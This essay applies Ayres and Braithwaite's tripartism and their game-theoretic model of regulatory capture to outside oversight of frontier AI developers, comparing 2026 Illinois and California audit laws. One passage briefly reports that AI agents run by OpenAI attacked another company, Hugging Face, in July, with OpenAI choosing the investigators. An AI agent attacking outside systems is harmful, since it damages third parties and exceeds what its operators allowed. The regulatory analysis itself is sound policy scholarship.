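# Choosing the public-interest group in tripartite regulation of frontier AI, and keeping it from capture

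## Why tripartism adds a public-interest group to regulation

Tripartism is a way of enforcing the law against companies. Enforcing a pollution or workplace safety law usually involves two parties, the government agency and the firm. Tripartism adds a public-interest group, such as a trade union or an environmental organisation, and gives it access to the regulator's information, a place in the negotiations and the right to take the firm to court. The legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed the idea in an article, *Tripartism* (1991), and in a chapter of their book *Responsive Regulation* (1992).

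The term "public-interest group" slightly overstates what Ayres and Braithwaite meant. They want whichever group can best fight for the interest the legislature meant to protect, even if that group is looking after its own members, as a union does when it polices safety law.

Ayres and Braithwaite begin their argument with an inspector who visits the same plant year after year. She learns which breaches do real harm, and the managers learn whether she keeps her word. Together they can agree on a cheap fix that works better than the one in the rulebook. But knowing the managers also makes it easier for her to overlook breaches. A guardian is captured when it comes to give weight to the regulated firm's interests in its own decisions, which can happen without money changing hands. Ayres and Braithwaite consider dislike of conflict one of the most plausible causes of capture.

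Peter Grabosky and Braithwaite studied ninety-six Australian regulatory agencies in the 1980s. Agencies tended to cooperate rather than prosecute when they dealt with few companies, when those companies belonged to a single industry, when the same inspectors kept meeting the same firms, and when many of the inspectors had come from the industry. Ayres and Braithwaite accept that either trust or capture could explain these findings. Repeated contact also makes bribery easier, because each side can sound the other out slowly and the payments can recur. That is why people looking for police corruption look much more at the squads that deal with gambling and prostitution than at the ones that chase burglars.

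Agencies have two old ways to prevent corrupt bargains between inspectors and firms, but both sacrifice cooperation. They can rotate inspectors, which leaves too little time to strike a corrupt bargain but also too little to build trust. Or they can bind inspectors to the letter of detailed rules, which leaves them nothing to offer a firm that has found a better method. Ayres and Braithwaite wanted to keep the same inspectors, give them wide discretion, and include a public-interest group in their dealings with firms.

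Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. A safety framework is a developer's published rules for testing its models for dangerous capabilities and limiting them. An agency that policed those frameworks would match the Australian list closely. It would oversee a handful of firms in one industry, meet the same people every time, and probably employ some inspectors who used to work for the firms. These conditions should make both cooperation and capture easy. A well-chosen public-interest group could catch problems that a friendly regulator lets pass, but a badly chosen one would lend credibility to a regulator that has stopped checking.

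### The game between regulator and firm

Ayres and Braithwaite took their model of enforcement from the political scientist John Scholz. *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement* (Scholz 1984) draws on two disputes in California. In one district, a firm and the air-pollution agency agreed on changes to the production process, which cut hydrocarbon emissions by more than the legally required scrubber (a device that cleans exhaust gas) would have, and cost less. In another district, a firm and the agency fought a costly legal battle over a similar rule. The firm then installed the smallest scrubber the law allowed and ran it as little as it could. Ayres and Braithwaite retell the example with sulfur in place of hydrocarbons. Each cell below gives the tons of pollution removed in a year and the firm's cost for that year.

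| | Agency cooperates (enforces flexibly) | Agency punishes (enforces every rule) |
|---|---|---|
| Firm complies | 100 tons; $2 million | 125 tons; $4 million |
| Firm evades | 50 tons; $1 million | 75 tons; $3 million |

Scholz's numbers illustrate the problem and are not measurements. Only the 100 and the 75 are based on the real disputes, and even those are his rough estimates. He made up the other two to show what each side had to fear. The firm might overstate how much pollution its new process saves, leaving the agency with 50 tons. Or the firm might pay for the new process in good faith and the agency might then demand the scrubber as well, an outcome that yields 125 tons and costs the firm $4 million.

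Game theorists label each payoff with a letter. R (the reward) is what each player gets when both cooperate, and P (the punishment) is what each gets when neither does. When only one cooperates, the player who cheats gets T (the temptation) and the other gets S (the sucker's payoff). For the agency, T, R, P and S are 125, 100, 75 and 50 tons. For the firm, they are costs of 1, 2, 3 and 4 million dollars.

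This is a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever the other does, the firm saves $1 million by evading and the agency removes another 25 tons by punishing. If they meet only once, the firm therefore evades and the agency punishes, which removes 75 tons and costs the firm $3 million, although both would prefer 100 tons and $2 million.

When a firm deals with an agency repeatedly, complying can cost it less than evading. The agency can play tit-for-tat, which means cooperating until the firm cheats, punishing the cheating, and cooperating again once it stops. The political scientist Robert Axelrod had run computer tournaments in which this rule consistently outperformed the strategies that game theorists submitted. Whether it works on a given firm depends on how much the firm values future money. Scholz assumed a cost of capital of 20 percent, about normal for an industrial company at the time, and treated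 a dollar next year as worth 80 cents today. By his formulas, such a firm facing a tit-for-tat agency pays $10 million in present value if it complies every year and $13 million if it evades every year. Evasion is cheaper only for a firm that values next year's dollar at less than 50 cents.

The agency also has to find out that the firm cheated. Scholz treats the agency's ignorance as a longer wait between rounds. If the agency needs two years to discover what the firm did, the firm gives the consequences only 64 percent of the weight it would give immediate ones, and some firms that would have complied will now cheat.

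The agency also has to be willing to punish. A captured agency stays in the bottom-left cell year after year, cooperating while the firm evades. Ayres and Braithwaite think this is the usual way regulation fails, much more common than harassment of honest firms, and they designed tripartism to fix it. They point out that a third of the ninety-six Australian agencies had brought no prosecutions in three years. That figure is weaker evidence than it sounds, since an agency whose firms all behave would not prosecute either, and Ayres and Braithwaite themselves believe that most firms cooperate. They also argue that a little capture does good, because an agency that cares somewhat about the firm is less inclined to harass it.

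### The three powers

Ayres and Braithwaite define tripartism by what the group receives:

- The group and all its members get access to all the information that the regulator has.
- The group sits at the negotiating table when the firm and the agency make their deals.
- The group has the same standing as the regulator to sue or prosecute under the statute. Standing is the legal right to bring an enforcement action.

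The powers depend on each other. A group without information cannot play tit-for-tat, because it cannot tell a cheating firm from an honest one. It will sometimes attack an honest firm and spare a cheating one, and each such mistake weakens the incentive to be honest. Under the payoffs above, a group that knows nothing at all does best by attacking every time, because it gets T instead of R if the firm was honest and P instead of S if it was not.

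A public-interest group needs standing to sue, because otherwise the agency and the firm can listen to it politely and carry on as before. Standing lets the group go to court over a breach that the agency ignores, and both the agency and the firm know that. Ayres and Braithwaite expect a sensible group to sue rarely, because litigation is expensive and leaves the decision to a judge. The threat of a suit can even help the agency's inspector stay on decent terms with the firm, because she can truthfully tell its managers that if she does not punish them, the group will.

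Elected safety representatives in unionised workplaces are the simplest example. When the government inspector arrives, the workers' representative goes round the plant with her, just as the company's safety officer does. He attends the closing meeting, asks questions, and receives the inspection report and any later correspondence. If the inspector declines to prosecute, or to shut down a machine that the representative thinks is dangerous, he can pursue the enforcement action himself. Most Australian states had reformed their safety laws along these lines by the time the book appeared. The state of Victoria had 14,000 workplace representatives and 200 government inspectors.

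The example favors the theory because nobody in government has to choose the group. The people at risk are on the premises and elect one of their own. People who live downwind of a factory don't already form a group that can elect a representative, and neither do people whom a dangerous AI model might harm. Even in a workplace, the representative needs outside help with chemistry and law. Ayres and Braithwaite say that tripartism will not work where the weaker party has no power base and no information base, and they want the state to pay for the advice.

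### One group or many

In the simple model, which Ayres and Braithwaite use through most of the book, one group holds the seat, the position of third party with its three powers. The state or a council of groups selects the group, which then elects the person who negotiates. Having a single group keeps decisions quick and leaves some chance of a real conversation, whereas many groups might only talk past each other. Ayres and Braithwaite confine this model to enforcing existing rules, and think one group is too narrow a base for writing new ones. In a note to *Tripartism*, they concede that picking one group raises hard questions about whether it is legitimate to exclude the others.

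But when they work out what capture would cost a firm, they assume a different arrangement, in which many groups have standing and any one of them can start an enforcement action alone. The firm has to win over every group, because if one holds out, whatever the firm spent on the others is wasted. They suggest that only a foolish company would offer a bribe to Ralph Nader, the American consumer advocate. When many groups take part, there is a fair chance that one of them includes someone like him.

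With a single selected group, the firm has only one more party to win over, so most of that protection is gone. Ayres and Braithwaite say little about this. In a later summary on his website, Braithwaite leaves the number open, arguing that money will capture and corrupt regulation without "some third party (or a number of them)". The number matters a good deal to whoever chooses the group, because one bad choice among twenty does little harm, but a bad choice of the only group can undo the whole arrangement.

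### Who guards the guardians

The people who watch inspectors can become too lenient, just as inspectors can, and Ayres and Braithwaite admit that history offers plenty of examples. Appointing someone to watch the group only recreates the problem one level up. The sociologist Susan Shapiro had described how societies respond to failures of trust by adding more and more layers of guardians, with no natural place to stop.

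Their solution is contestable guardianship, in which rival groups or rival leaders can replace a guardian who sells out. They borrowed the idea from the economics of contestable markets, where even a lone seller keeps prices down because a high price would draw in a competitor. In the simple model, groups compete for the seat, and ambitious members within each group compete to be its negotiator, ready to accuse the current one of siding with the firm.

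For this to work, ordinary members must be able to find out what deals their leaders made, and someone must want to replace those leaders, but mass participation is not necessary. Braithwaite had headed the Australian Federation of Consumer Organisations, which put consumer representatives on government committees. Hardly any consumers read the representatives' reports, but some staff, most of the executive and a few former representatives did, and they occasionally forced someone out. The federation also used the threat of entry on the committees that write product standards. It sat on about fifty at a time. It declined seats on many others "for the time being" but asked for their drafts and minutes, so those committees knew it might still join. Ross Cheit, who studied how such standards are made, disagreed and argued that it matters who actually takes part, not who could.

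Ayres and Braithwaite draw an analogy with markets, but they acknowledge that few real markets behave as the theory of contestability predicts. Some economists had hoped that airline routes would, and several studies found otherwise. Ayres and Braithwaite reply that this proves nothing about politics. They may be right, but then the theory can't support their claim about politics either. The remaining support is the experience of one federation and a prediction that rivals will appear once the seat is worth having.

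Contestability is mainly a cure for groups that are too soft on the firm. Groups can also be too hard on it, and Ayres and Braithwaite distinguish four types:

- A rational group plays tit-for-tat, and goes to court when a captured regulator lets a cheating firm off.
- A captured group lets the firm cheat, as a captured regulator would.
- A tempted group sees a short-term gain in punishing a firm that is cooperating, and takes it.
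- A zealous group attacks a cooperating firm even when the attack sets back its own cause.

Ayres and Braithwaite worry most about zealous public-interest groups. They argue that excluding groups from regulation makes them zealous and that including them cures this, though their evidence was thin and mixed. Contestability might even make groups more zealous, since the easiest accusation to make against a leader who has made a sensible compromise is that she sold out.

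Ayres and Braithwaite call their case for tripartism "purely theoretical" in the article, and write in the book that tripartism "is not a practical proposal ready for implementation". They had not compared the cost of three-party enforcement with that of ordinary enforcement. They wanted trials, industry by industry, and Braithwaite was already exploring one in nursing homes, where an elected council of residents would negotiate with the owner and the inspector. He picked nursing homes because he could think of no group harder to empower than their residents. Ayres and Braithwaite doubted that consumer groups on technical committees could realistically be equal partners with industry and government, but hoped that the groups might at least become "credible watchdogs".

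## What it costs a firm to capture the group

Ayres and Braithwaite argue that public-interest groups can make capture too expensive for the firm. They support this with a mathematical model that extends Scholz's game, in which the agency cares only about removing pollution. In their model, the firm can lobby the agency, and any group that joins it, until they also care about the firm's profits.

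### When a guardian stops punishing

The model adds one quantity to the game. The capture weight, α, is the share, from 0 to 1, that the firm's payoff has in a guardian's own payoff. The guardian can be the regulator or a group, and its payoff is

α × (the firm's payoff) + (1 − α) × (the guardian's payoff if uncaptured).

At 0 the guardian cares only about the interest the law protects, and at 1 it wants whatever the firm wants. Tons of pollution and dollars can't be averaged together, so Ayres and Braithwaite express both in money. For simplicity, they also give the firm and the uncaptured guardian the same four payoffs, T, R, P and S.

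The book gives the two thresholds derived below but has no worked example. To keep the arithmetic simple, the calculations here use the invented values T = 8, R = 6, P = 5 and S = 0.

| | Guardian cooperates | Guardian punishes |
|---|---|---|
| Firm cooperates | Firm 6, guardian 6 | Firm 0, guardian 8 |
| Firm cheats | Firm 8, guardian 0 | Firm 5, guardian 5 |

A frontier developer might cheat by skipping a test it promised in its safety framework. If a guardian sued over a missed formality even though the testing was sound, it would be attacking a cooperating developer.

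Suppose the firm cooperates. If the guardian also cooperates, both get 6, so the weighted average of their payoffs is 6 whatever the capture weight α. If the guardian attacks, it gets 8 and the firm gets 0, so the average is 8(1 − α), which is less than 6 when α exceeds 0.25. In general, the guardian stops attacking a cooperating firm when α exceeds (T − R)/(T − S), where T is the payoff for attacking a cooperator (8 here), R is the payoff for mutual cooperation (6), and S is the payoff for cooperating while being attacked (0).

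If the firm cheats, punishing it gives both sides 5, so the weighted average is also 5. Not punishing it gives the guardian 0 and the firm 8, for a weighted average of 8α, which exceeds 5 when α is above 0.625. In general, the guardian stops punishing a cheating firm when α exceeds (P − S)/(T − S).

In a single encounter, a guardian below 0.25 attacks every firm and one above 0.625 punishes none. The best guardian falls between these values and punishes cheats but leaves cooperating firms alone, much as a tit-for-tat player would, even if it never expects to meet the same firm again.

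Whether the firm cooperates depends on the order of moves. Ayres and Braithwaite suggest in a note that the firm lobbies and chooses its conduct before the guardian responds. A firm facing a guardian at 0.4 then gets 6 for cooperating and 5 for cheating, so it cooperates. If both sides moved simultaneously and only once, the firm would still do better by cheating.

### Three forms of capture

Ayres and Braithwaite distinguish three forms of capture by where the firm and the guardian start and end up. The totals below add the firm's payoff to the guardian's uncaptured payoff, which represents the payoff to the rest of society.

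| Form of capture | Start | End | Change for the firm | Change for the public | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inefficient | Both cooperate | Firm cheats unpunished | +2 | −6 | 12 to 8 |
| Zero-sum | Both are hostile | Firm cheats unpunished | +3 | −5 | 10 to 8 |
| Efficient | Both are hostile | Both cooperate | +1 | +1 | 10 to 12 |

Capture can be efficient because an uncaptured guardian ignores the harm it does to the firm, which is also part of society. A guardian that gives some weight to the firm's interests stops harming it when the harm would exceed the benefit to everyone else.

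The name "zero-sum" is misleading. Ayres and Braithwaite chose it because theory alone can't settle whether the firm gains more than the public loses. They expect the public to lose more in many industries, and lobbying also uses up resources. They also consider this form of capture unfair because it rewards cheats over law-abiding firms and harms the people who breathe the pollution.

A firm gains more from buying permission to cheat when its relations with the guardian are already hostile (3 in the example) than when they are good (2). A note in the book reverses this comparison, though its conclusion is right. Ayres and Braithwaite still expect inefficient capture to be more common than zero-sum capture, because they think few firms and regulators are hostile to begin with.

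### How much room there is between the thresholds

A guardian with a capture weight of one half cares equally about the firm and the public, so it tries to maximize their combined payoff. Mutual cooperation gives the largest combined payoff, so the guardian never attacks a cooperating firm. Ayres and Braithwaite use this to prove that the threshold for sparing cooperating firms is always below one half.

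The book does not give a matching result for the threshold at which guardians let cheats off, but the derivation is short. The threshold, (P − S)/(T − S), is above one half when 2P − 2S is greater than T − S, which simplifies to T + S being less than 2P. This means that unpunished cheating leaves a lower total than mutual hostility. In the example, T + S is 8 and 2P is 10, so the condition holds. Whenever it holds, a guardian that cares equally about both sides treats both kinds of firm correctly.

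If cheating is less harmful than that, there may be no good capture weight. The book's formulas leave a gap between the thresholds only if P − S is greater than T − R. Scholz's pollution figures don't meet this condition. In his table, punishing removes another 25 tons and costs the firm another $2 million whether the firm has complied or evaded. A guardian that weighs those two amounts reaches the same answer in both cases, however much sympathy it has for the firm, so in a single encounter it punishes either every firm or none.

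A group that expects to deal with the firm for years doesn't need a capture weight of 0.25 to cooperate. By Axelrod's conditions, two tit-for-tat players with the payoffs 8, 6, 5 and 0 keep cooperating if a payoff in the next round is worth more than two-thirds of the same payoff now, and a completely uncaptured guardian can meet that condition. A capture weight of 0.125 makes cooperation easier for the guardian, because attacking a cooperating firm is then worth 7 to it instead of 8, and its threshold falls from two-thirds to half. The firm's payoff from attacking is still 8, so its threshold stays at two-thirds.

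The upper limit is also less exact when the game is repeated, a point the book does not make. A guardian at 0.7 gets 5.6 from letting the firm cheat and 5 from punishing it, but it would get 6 if the firm cooperated. If it is patient, it may punish now to get the firm to cooperate later.

Ayres and Braithwaite would rather widen the range of α at which a guardian does the job well than aim for an exact value. They want colleagues to disapprove of guardians who harass honest firms or let cheats off. Suppose this disapproval lowers a guardian's payoff by one point in either case. The guardian then stops attacking cooperating firms once α reaches 0.125 and keeps punishing cheats until α reaches 0.75, so a much wider range of people would do the job well. They add that it probably costs a firm less to persuade a guardian to be fair than to sell out. That seems plausible, but they offer no evidence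 on either cost.

### Why each group adds to the bill

So far the firm has faced one guardian. Now suppose N groups have standing alongside the regulator. If the regulator and nine groups have capture weights of 0.8 and a tenth has a weight of 0.3, the tenth sues. The firm's effective level of capture therefore equals that of the least captured guardian.

To cheat safely, the firm has to bring every guardian above the threshold of 0.625. It gains nothing by raising any one further than the others. Ayres and Braithwaite assume that each of the N groups costs as much to capture as the regulator does, so capturing them all costs N + 1 times as much as capturing the regulator alone. The gain from cheating stays the same however many guardians there are.

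If each guardian costs 1.2, the example gives these results:

| Groups with standing | Cost of capturing everyone | Net gain from cheating, if both sides were cooperating | Net gain from cheating, if both sides were hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| One | 2.4 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| Two | 3.6 | −1.6 | −0.6 |

With no public-interest group, a firm profits from capturing the regulator whether their relationship is cooperative or hostile. One group is enough to protect a cooperative relationship, but in a hostile one the firm would still profit from capturing both the regulator and the group. With two groups, capture would be unprofitable even in a hostile relationship.

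Having two groups would stop the firm from buying permission to cheat, but it would also stop the firm from buying cooperation. If the cost of influence rises in proportion to α, bringing a guardian to α = 0.25, where it stops attacking honest firms, costs 0.48. Moving from hostility to cooperation is worth 1 to the firm. With one group, the firm has two guardians to influence and would spend 0.96, which is less than it gains. With two groups, it has three guardians to influence and would spend 1.44, which is more than it gains. Ayres and Braithwaite don't want to deter efficient capture of this kind, which is another reason they want the groups to share the regulator's sense of what is reasonable.

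The table also assumes that the firm has to pay again for every round of cheating. If it pays once and then cheats for five years in a hostile relationship, it gains 15 before any discounting, and capture stops being profitable only when there are twelve groups. The number of groups needed therefore depends on how long influence lasts and how much money is at stake. *Corporations and Regulators* (2013), a later game-theoretic paper, gives a reason to expect high stakes. In its model, capture occurs when the corporation gains more than the regulator loses, and the regulator's loss is mostly the risk of legal penalties and disgrace. The paper argues that the corporation's gain is usually so much larger that "widespread capture can be expected". It lists widely distributed regulatory control among the remedies, which fits the case for many groups, though this too is a result from a model and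 not a count of captured agencies.

### What a single seat gives up

The protection in the table comes from groups that can each sue on their own. Suppose ten suitable groups exist. If all ten have standing, the firm has to pay 13.2 to capture them and the regulator. If the selector gives one of them the seat and leaves the other nine without standing, the firm pays 2.4. The group with the seat adds 1.2 to the firm's cost, compared with 12 for all ten, so nine-tenths of the extra protection is gone.

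Outsiders can restore some of the cost of capture if they can compete to become guardians. Ayres and Braithwaite say that with perfect competition among guardians, the firm would have to pay an infinite number of bribes, because a new group or leader would replace each one it bought.

In the example, competition for the seat can be far from perfect and still make capture unprofitable. Suppose a firm in a hostile relationship would pay 2.4 for the regulator and the seat-holder in order to gain 3. Capture stops being profitable if there is more than a one-in-five chance that an honest rival takes the seat in time to punish the cheating. If the firm has time to buy each newcomer as well, and each newcomer faces the same risk of replacement, the chance has to be more than one in three. These are modest odds, but a selector would need some reason to believe that a rival could take over that quickly,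 and a rule that merely allows replacement doesn't provide one.

A second group might not need to be present all the time. Kofman and Lawarree (1996) studied an employer who sends a supervisor to check on a worker and worries that the two will collude. They designed rewards and punishments that make two supervisors police each other, to avoid an endless chain of supervisors. Because double-checking costs money, they also asked whether sending the second supervisor only some of the time would be enough. In the example here, a second honest group that examined the firm without warning one time in four would make zero-sum capture unprofitable, because the expected gain would fall from 3 to 2.25.

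Some groups also cost more to capture than others, and with a single seat this may matter more than anything else. If the group in that seat costs 0.3 to capture, the firm's total cost is 1.5 and cheating is profitable from either starting point. If the group costs 3, the total is 4.2, which is more than the firm would pay to capture the regulator and two ordinary groups. One well-chosen group can therefore protect better than several ordinary ones. But a firm with any influence over the selector will push for the cheap group, and the selector may not be able to tell which group is cheap.

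### The people who can't be bought

Ayres and Braithwaite admit that it is usually unrealistic to assume every group costs the same to capture. They think this assumption understates their case, because no firm could capture an activist like Ralph Nader at any price. If one group in ten is led by such a person, and groups are independent of each other, ten groups have a 65 percent chance of including at least one such leader, compared with 10 percent for a single group chosen at random.

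Unfortunately, the least captured guardian also decides what happens to an honest firm, so when many groups have standing, the most hostile one can end cooperation for all of them. Suppose that the regulator and nine groups are at 0.4, while a tenth group is at 0.1 and doesn't care about future dealings. Attacking a cooperating firm is worth 7.2 to the tenth group and leaving it alone is worth 6, so it attacks. The firm now gets 0 for cooperating and 5 for cheating, so it starts to cheat. The total falls from 12 to 10, and even the hostile group's own cause gets 5 instead of 6.

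Being impossible to buy is different from being hostile, though the book's discussion tends to conflate them. A person whose capture weight stays at 0.4 whatever the firm spends would be an ideal guardian, but one whose weight stays at 0 will attack honest firms unless repeated dealings or colleagues restrain her. A selector who looks only for people the firm can't buy could easily end up with the second kind.

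Some incorruptible people don't fit the model because they aren't trying to maximise anything. Ayres and Braithwaite give the example of a union that insists on spending millions to dig out trapped miners even if this leaves no money for improvements that would save more lives later. No value of α describes such a union, because it isn't trading one payoff against another.

Courts offer some protection against hostile groups. A group that sues a cooperating firm has to persuade a judge, and the firm and the regulator will both give evidence against it. In the model, any group can end cooperation by deciding to sue, without having to persuade a judge. If judges throw out weak cases, a hostile group does less damage than the example suggests. But a judge who defers to the regulator may also throw out a sound case against a captured regulator, and then the group's threat to sue is no safeguard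 against capture. Deference seems especially likely in disputes about AI models, where a judge would have trouble assessing the technical evidence without help.

### When one cause captures everyone

Ayres and Braithwaite assume that the firm buys capture through lobbying, which for them includes written submissions and time spent making friends as well as bribes. They concede that capture can also happen without payment, which weakens the N + 1 result more than they acknowledge. The firm's lobbying cost rises with each group only if it has to win each one over separately. If the regulator and all the groups hire from the same few companies and already share those companies' outlook, every guardian may start above 0.625, in which case adding more guardians costs the firm nothing.

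This is a realistic worry for AI. *Both eyes open* (2023) is a formal study of regulatory markets, in which private regulators would oversee AI companies. It notes that the people qualified to regulate an industry have often worked in it, which can lead to group-think about the risks. It still argues that many private regulators with diverse and overlapping duties are more likely to avoid capture than a public regulator. Its model doesn't include capture, so this claim is an informed guess, and it depends on the regulators being diverse. Five groups staffed by former employees of one developer may protect the public less than two groups with no shared background.

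The model also assumes that a firm breaks the law only when cheating pays. Ayres and Braithwaite list other reasons: firms may not know what the law requires, may be too badly managed to obey it, or may oppose it on principle. Making capture more expensive doesn't address these. A group with the regulator's information might still spot the breach, but that benefit comes from having a second monitor and doesn't depend on the cost of capture.

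### Other models in which some capture helps

Later economists also found, for different reasons, that a complete ban on capture can be a mistake. Kofman and Lawarree (1996), in *On the optimality of allowing collusion*, consider an owner who relies on an auditor's report about a manager but can't tell whether the auditor is honest. To prevent collusion, she has to reward every auditor for refusing bribes, including the honest ones who would have refused anyway. If she allows collusion, the dishonest auditors weaken the deterrent. Collusion does no good in itself in this model, so she tolerates it only when preventing it costs more. In *On optimality of illegal collusion in contracts*, the person at the top does better by encouraging some collusion between a supervisor and the supervised agent, provided that illegal deals are cheap enough to arrange.

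*Regulatory capture and quality* (Tai, 2016) has the model closest to the selector's problem. Like Ayres and Braithwaite, Tai treats capture as a change in what an official wants. An industry can cause this change through lobbying that does nothing else, or through lobbying that also supplies useful information. If lobbying can't change what the official wants, the industry has less reason to supply the information. Tai concludes that whoever appoints the official should generally prefer someone who starts out more opposed to the industry than the appointer is, but who can be persuaded by good information.

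Tai models officials who make policy, and illustrates the argument with two rulemakings at the US Securities and Exchange Commission. A group that enforces existing rules has a narrower job, but it also depends on the firm for much of what it knows. Tai's result therefore suggests that whoever selects the group should consider what would change its mind as well as how hostile it is now. A group that starts near 0.1 and moves to 0.4 when a developer shows it sound test results could be a better choice than one that stays at 0.4 whatever the developer does, because the first group gives the developer a reason to run the tests and share the results.

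## Who oversees frontier AI developers from outside in 2026

Outsiders already check parts of frontier developers' safety work, but in 2026 the developer usually chooses them. Illinois will require large developers to hire an auditor every year but lets them choose which one. California will approve and register auditors, but developers don't have to hire one. After AI agents run by OpenAI attacked another company in July, OpenAI chose the outside researchers who investigated.

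None of these outsiders is a public-interest group in Ayres and Braithwaite's sense. They check facts, whereas the third party in tripartism contests decisions.

### Checking facts and contesting decisions

An auditor checks whether a company followed a rule and reports the result. An evaluator tests a model, or studies something it did, and reports the results. A public-interest group uses findings like these to argue about what the company and the regulator should do next.

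Suppose a developer promises in its safety framework to test whether a new model could help someone build a biological weapon, then runs a short, easy version of the test. An auditor can confirm that the test took place, and an evaluator can run a harder version and report that the model gives dangerous help, but neither has the job of stopping the release. A public-interest group would argue for delaying the release and object if the regulator let it go ahead.

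One organisation would find it hard to be both an auditor and a public-interest group. An auditor needs the company to let it back in next year, and it would soon lose its clients if it sued them, as a public-interest group must be ready to do. But the group could still use the auditor's findings.

### Four arrangements compared

The table covers the Illinois audits, California's two new laws and the outside investigation of the July attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

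| | Illinois annual audits (SB 315) | California verification organisations (SB 813) | California registered auditors (AB 1405) | Hugging Face investigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the outsider? | The developer | A state agency designates it, and a company may then hire it | The company that wants an audit | OpenAI |
| Who pays? | The developer | The company may pay market rates | The company may pay a reasonable fee | No fee, but OpenAI gave about $400,000 of free credits for using its models |
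| What may the outsider see? | Everything reasonably necessary for the audit | Whatever the company agrees to show | Whatever the company agrees to show | Data that OpenAI supplied, and staff it made available |
| Does it sit in negotiations between firm and regulator? | No | No | No | No |
| Can it enforce the law? | No | No | No | No |
| Who can remove it? | The developer, by hiring another auditor next year | The state agency, by ending the designation | The state agency, by striking it off the register | OpenAI controlled its access |

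No audits have taken place yet under the three laws. Illinois developers must start hiring auditors in 2028. California's agency has until January 2028 to set its criteria for verification organisations, and its register of auditors is due in January 2029. Until then, outsiders can inspect a developer under any of these arrangements only with the developer's permission.

### Illinois lets the developer choose its auditor

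Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on July 6, 2026. It applies to companies that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations and that, together with their affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous year. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), each company must publish a safety framework, follow it, and pay for an annual independent audit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes the Act as the first American law to require such audits of frontier developers.

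Under the Senate's text of the Illinois General Assembly's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer "retains" the auditor, which must have experience of working with people who understand the safety of frontier models. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the work but can't make the payment depend on the result. The text gives the state no part in approving the auditor, and since the developer hires one each year, it can replace one it dislikes without giving a reason.

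This is the risk described in the model of capture. If five firms are competent to do the audit and one is known to be lenient, the developer can choose that one. The bill makes this harder to hide, because the audit report must name the people who worked on it and disclose any conflicts of interest.

The auditor's access is the best part of the arrangement. The developer must let the auditor see all the materials the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of documents that the public sees only in part. But the developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises, forbid copying, restrict note-taking and demand confidentiality.

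The auditor may see more than the state does. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send one to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. If they ask for access to the report, the Senate's text still lets the developer redact it to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Another clause exempts any unredacted copy the state holds from public-records requests, so the drafters apparently expected the state to obtain one sometimes. Tripartism gives the outside group whatever information the regulator has, but here the regulator may have less than the auditor, who works for the developer.

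The auditor also has to judge the developer largely by the developer's own rules. The framework must describe the thresholds for deciding when a model's abilities could be catastrophic, but the developer sets them. A developer that sets them too high and then respects them could pass its audit. The auditor can recommend better ways of ensuring compliance, but the bill doesn't require an assessment of whether the framework would keep anyone safe, which a public-interest group would want to argue about.

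If the audit finds a violation, only the attorney general can take the developer to court. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company the Act covers, $1 million is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue. A developer that can easily afford the fine has little reason to spend money capturing its auditor. It may worry more about embarrassment, since it has to publish the report.

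The Act gives other people very little. Members of the public can report a serious safety incident, but under the Senate's text the state "shall" review developers' reports and only "may" review the public's. The text also exempts from public-records requests all incident reports, the developer's assessments of risks from its internal use of its models, and any of the auditor's working papers that the state receives. An environmental or consumer group that wanted to check an auditor's conclusion would have to work from the redacted report.

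### California approves auditors that nobody has to hire

Two California laws took their final form on September 9, 2026. SB 813 creates a class of approved evaluators called independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors.

SB 813 comes closest to having the state choose the outside group. Under the signed text (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026), California's Government Operations Agency decides which organisations have shown that they can assess the risks of AI models. The agency must consider whether applicants have technical staff, manage their conflicts of interest and are free of the assessed company's control. It must also write procedures for suspending or removing an organisation that take account of conflicts of interest, false statements, poor records and weak cybersecurity.

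But the law also says that no AI company has to hire a verification organisation or undergo an audit. The office of Senator McNerney, the law's author, calls the framework voluntary. The agency can therefore keep a bad evaluator off its list, but it can't require a developer to use any evaluator. Each verification organisation must report every year to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on funding changes that could affect its independence. These reports would help people judge whether a company had captured it, although the organisation may redact them.

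The companies also have a stronger claim to a say in the criteria than public-interest groups do. The agency must set up working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. It consults consumer, labor and civil society organisations "as appropriate", as part of a long list of bodies. The agency could also invite them into the working groups, but the law doesn't require it to.

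Earlier versions of SB 813 would have given evaluators more influence. Under one version, the attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify models, and developers of certified models would have gained immunity from civil lawsuits over harm those models caused, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). A later version, analysed by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, would have set up a state commission to write minimum and advanced safety standards.

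Dropping the immunity was probably good for independence. A certificate that blocked lawsuits would have been very valuable to developers, giving them a strong reason to seek out the most lenient certifier. Under the final law, a court in such a case may consider that an audit took place, but the audit doesn't decide the case. However, without the immunity, developers have less reason to hire an evaluator at all.

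California's AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register with the state from January 2029, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The rule covers anyone who sells or carries out an audit of the systems a company uses to comply with state law on AI. Registering takes some paperwork and a fee, and the state must make clear that it doesn't endorse anyone on the register. California's frontier-AI law doesn't require an audit, so the register matters to frontier developers mainly when they choose to buy an audit of their compliance with state law.

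The independence rules bar auditors from checking their own work. Auditors also may not assign anyone who, in the past 12 months, held a position of responsibility at the company in the area being audited. An individual auditor may not look for a job with the company during the audit. An earlier version would also have barred auditors from taking a job there for 12 months afterwards, but the final version doesn't, so an auditor can start negotiating for one as soon as the audit ends. Licensed accountants count as meeting the independence rules if they follow their own profession's standards.

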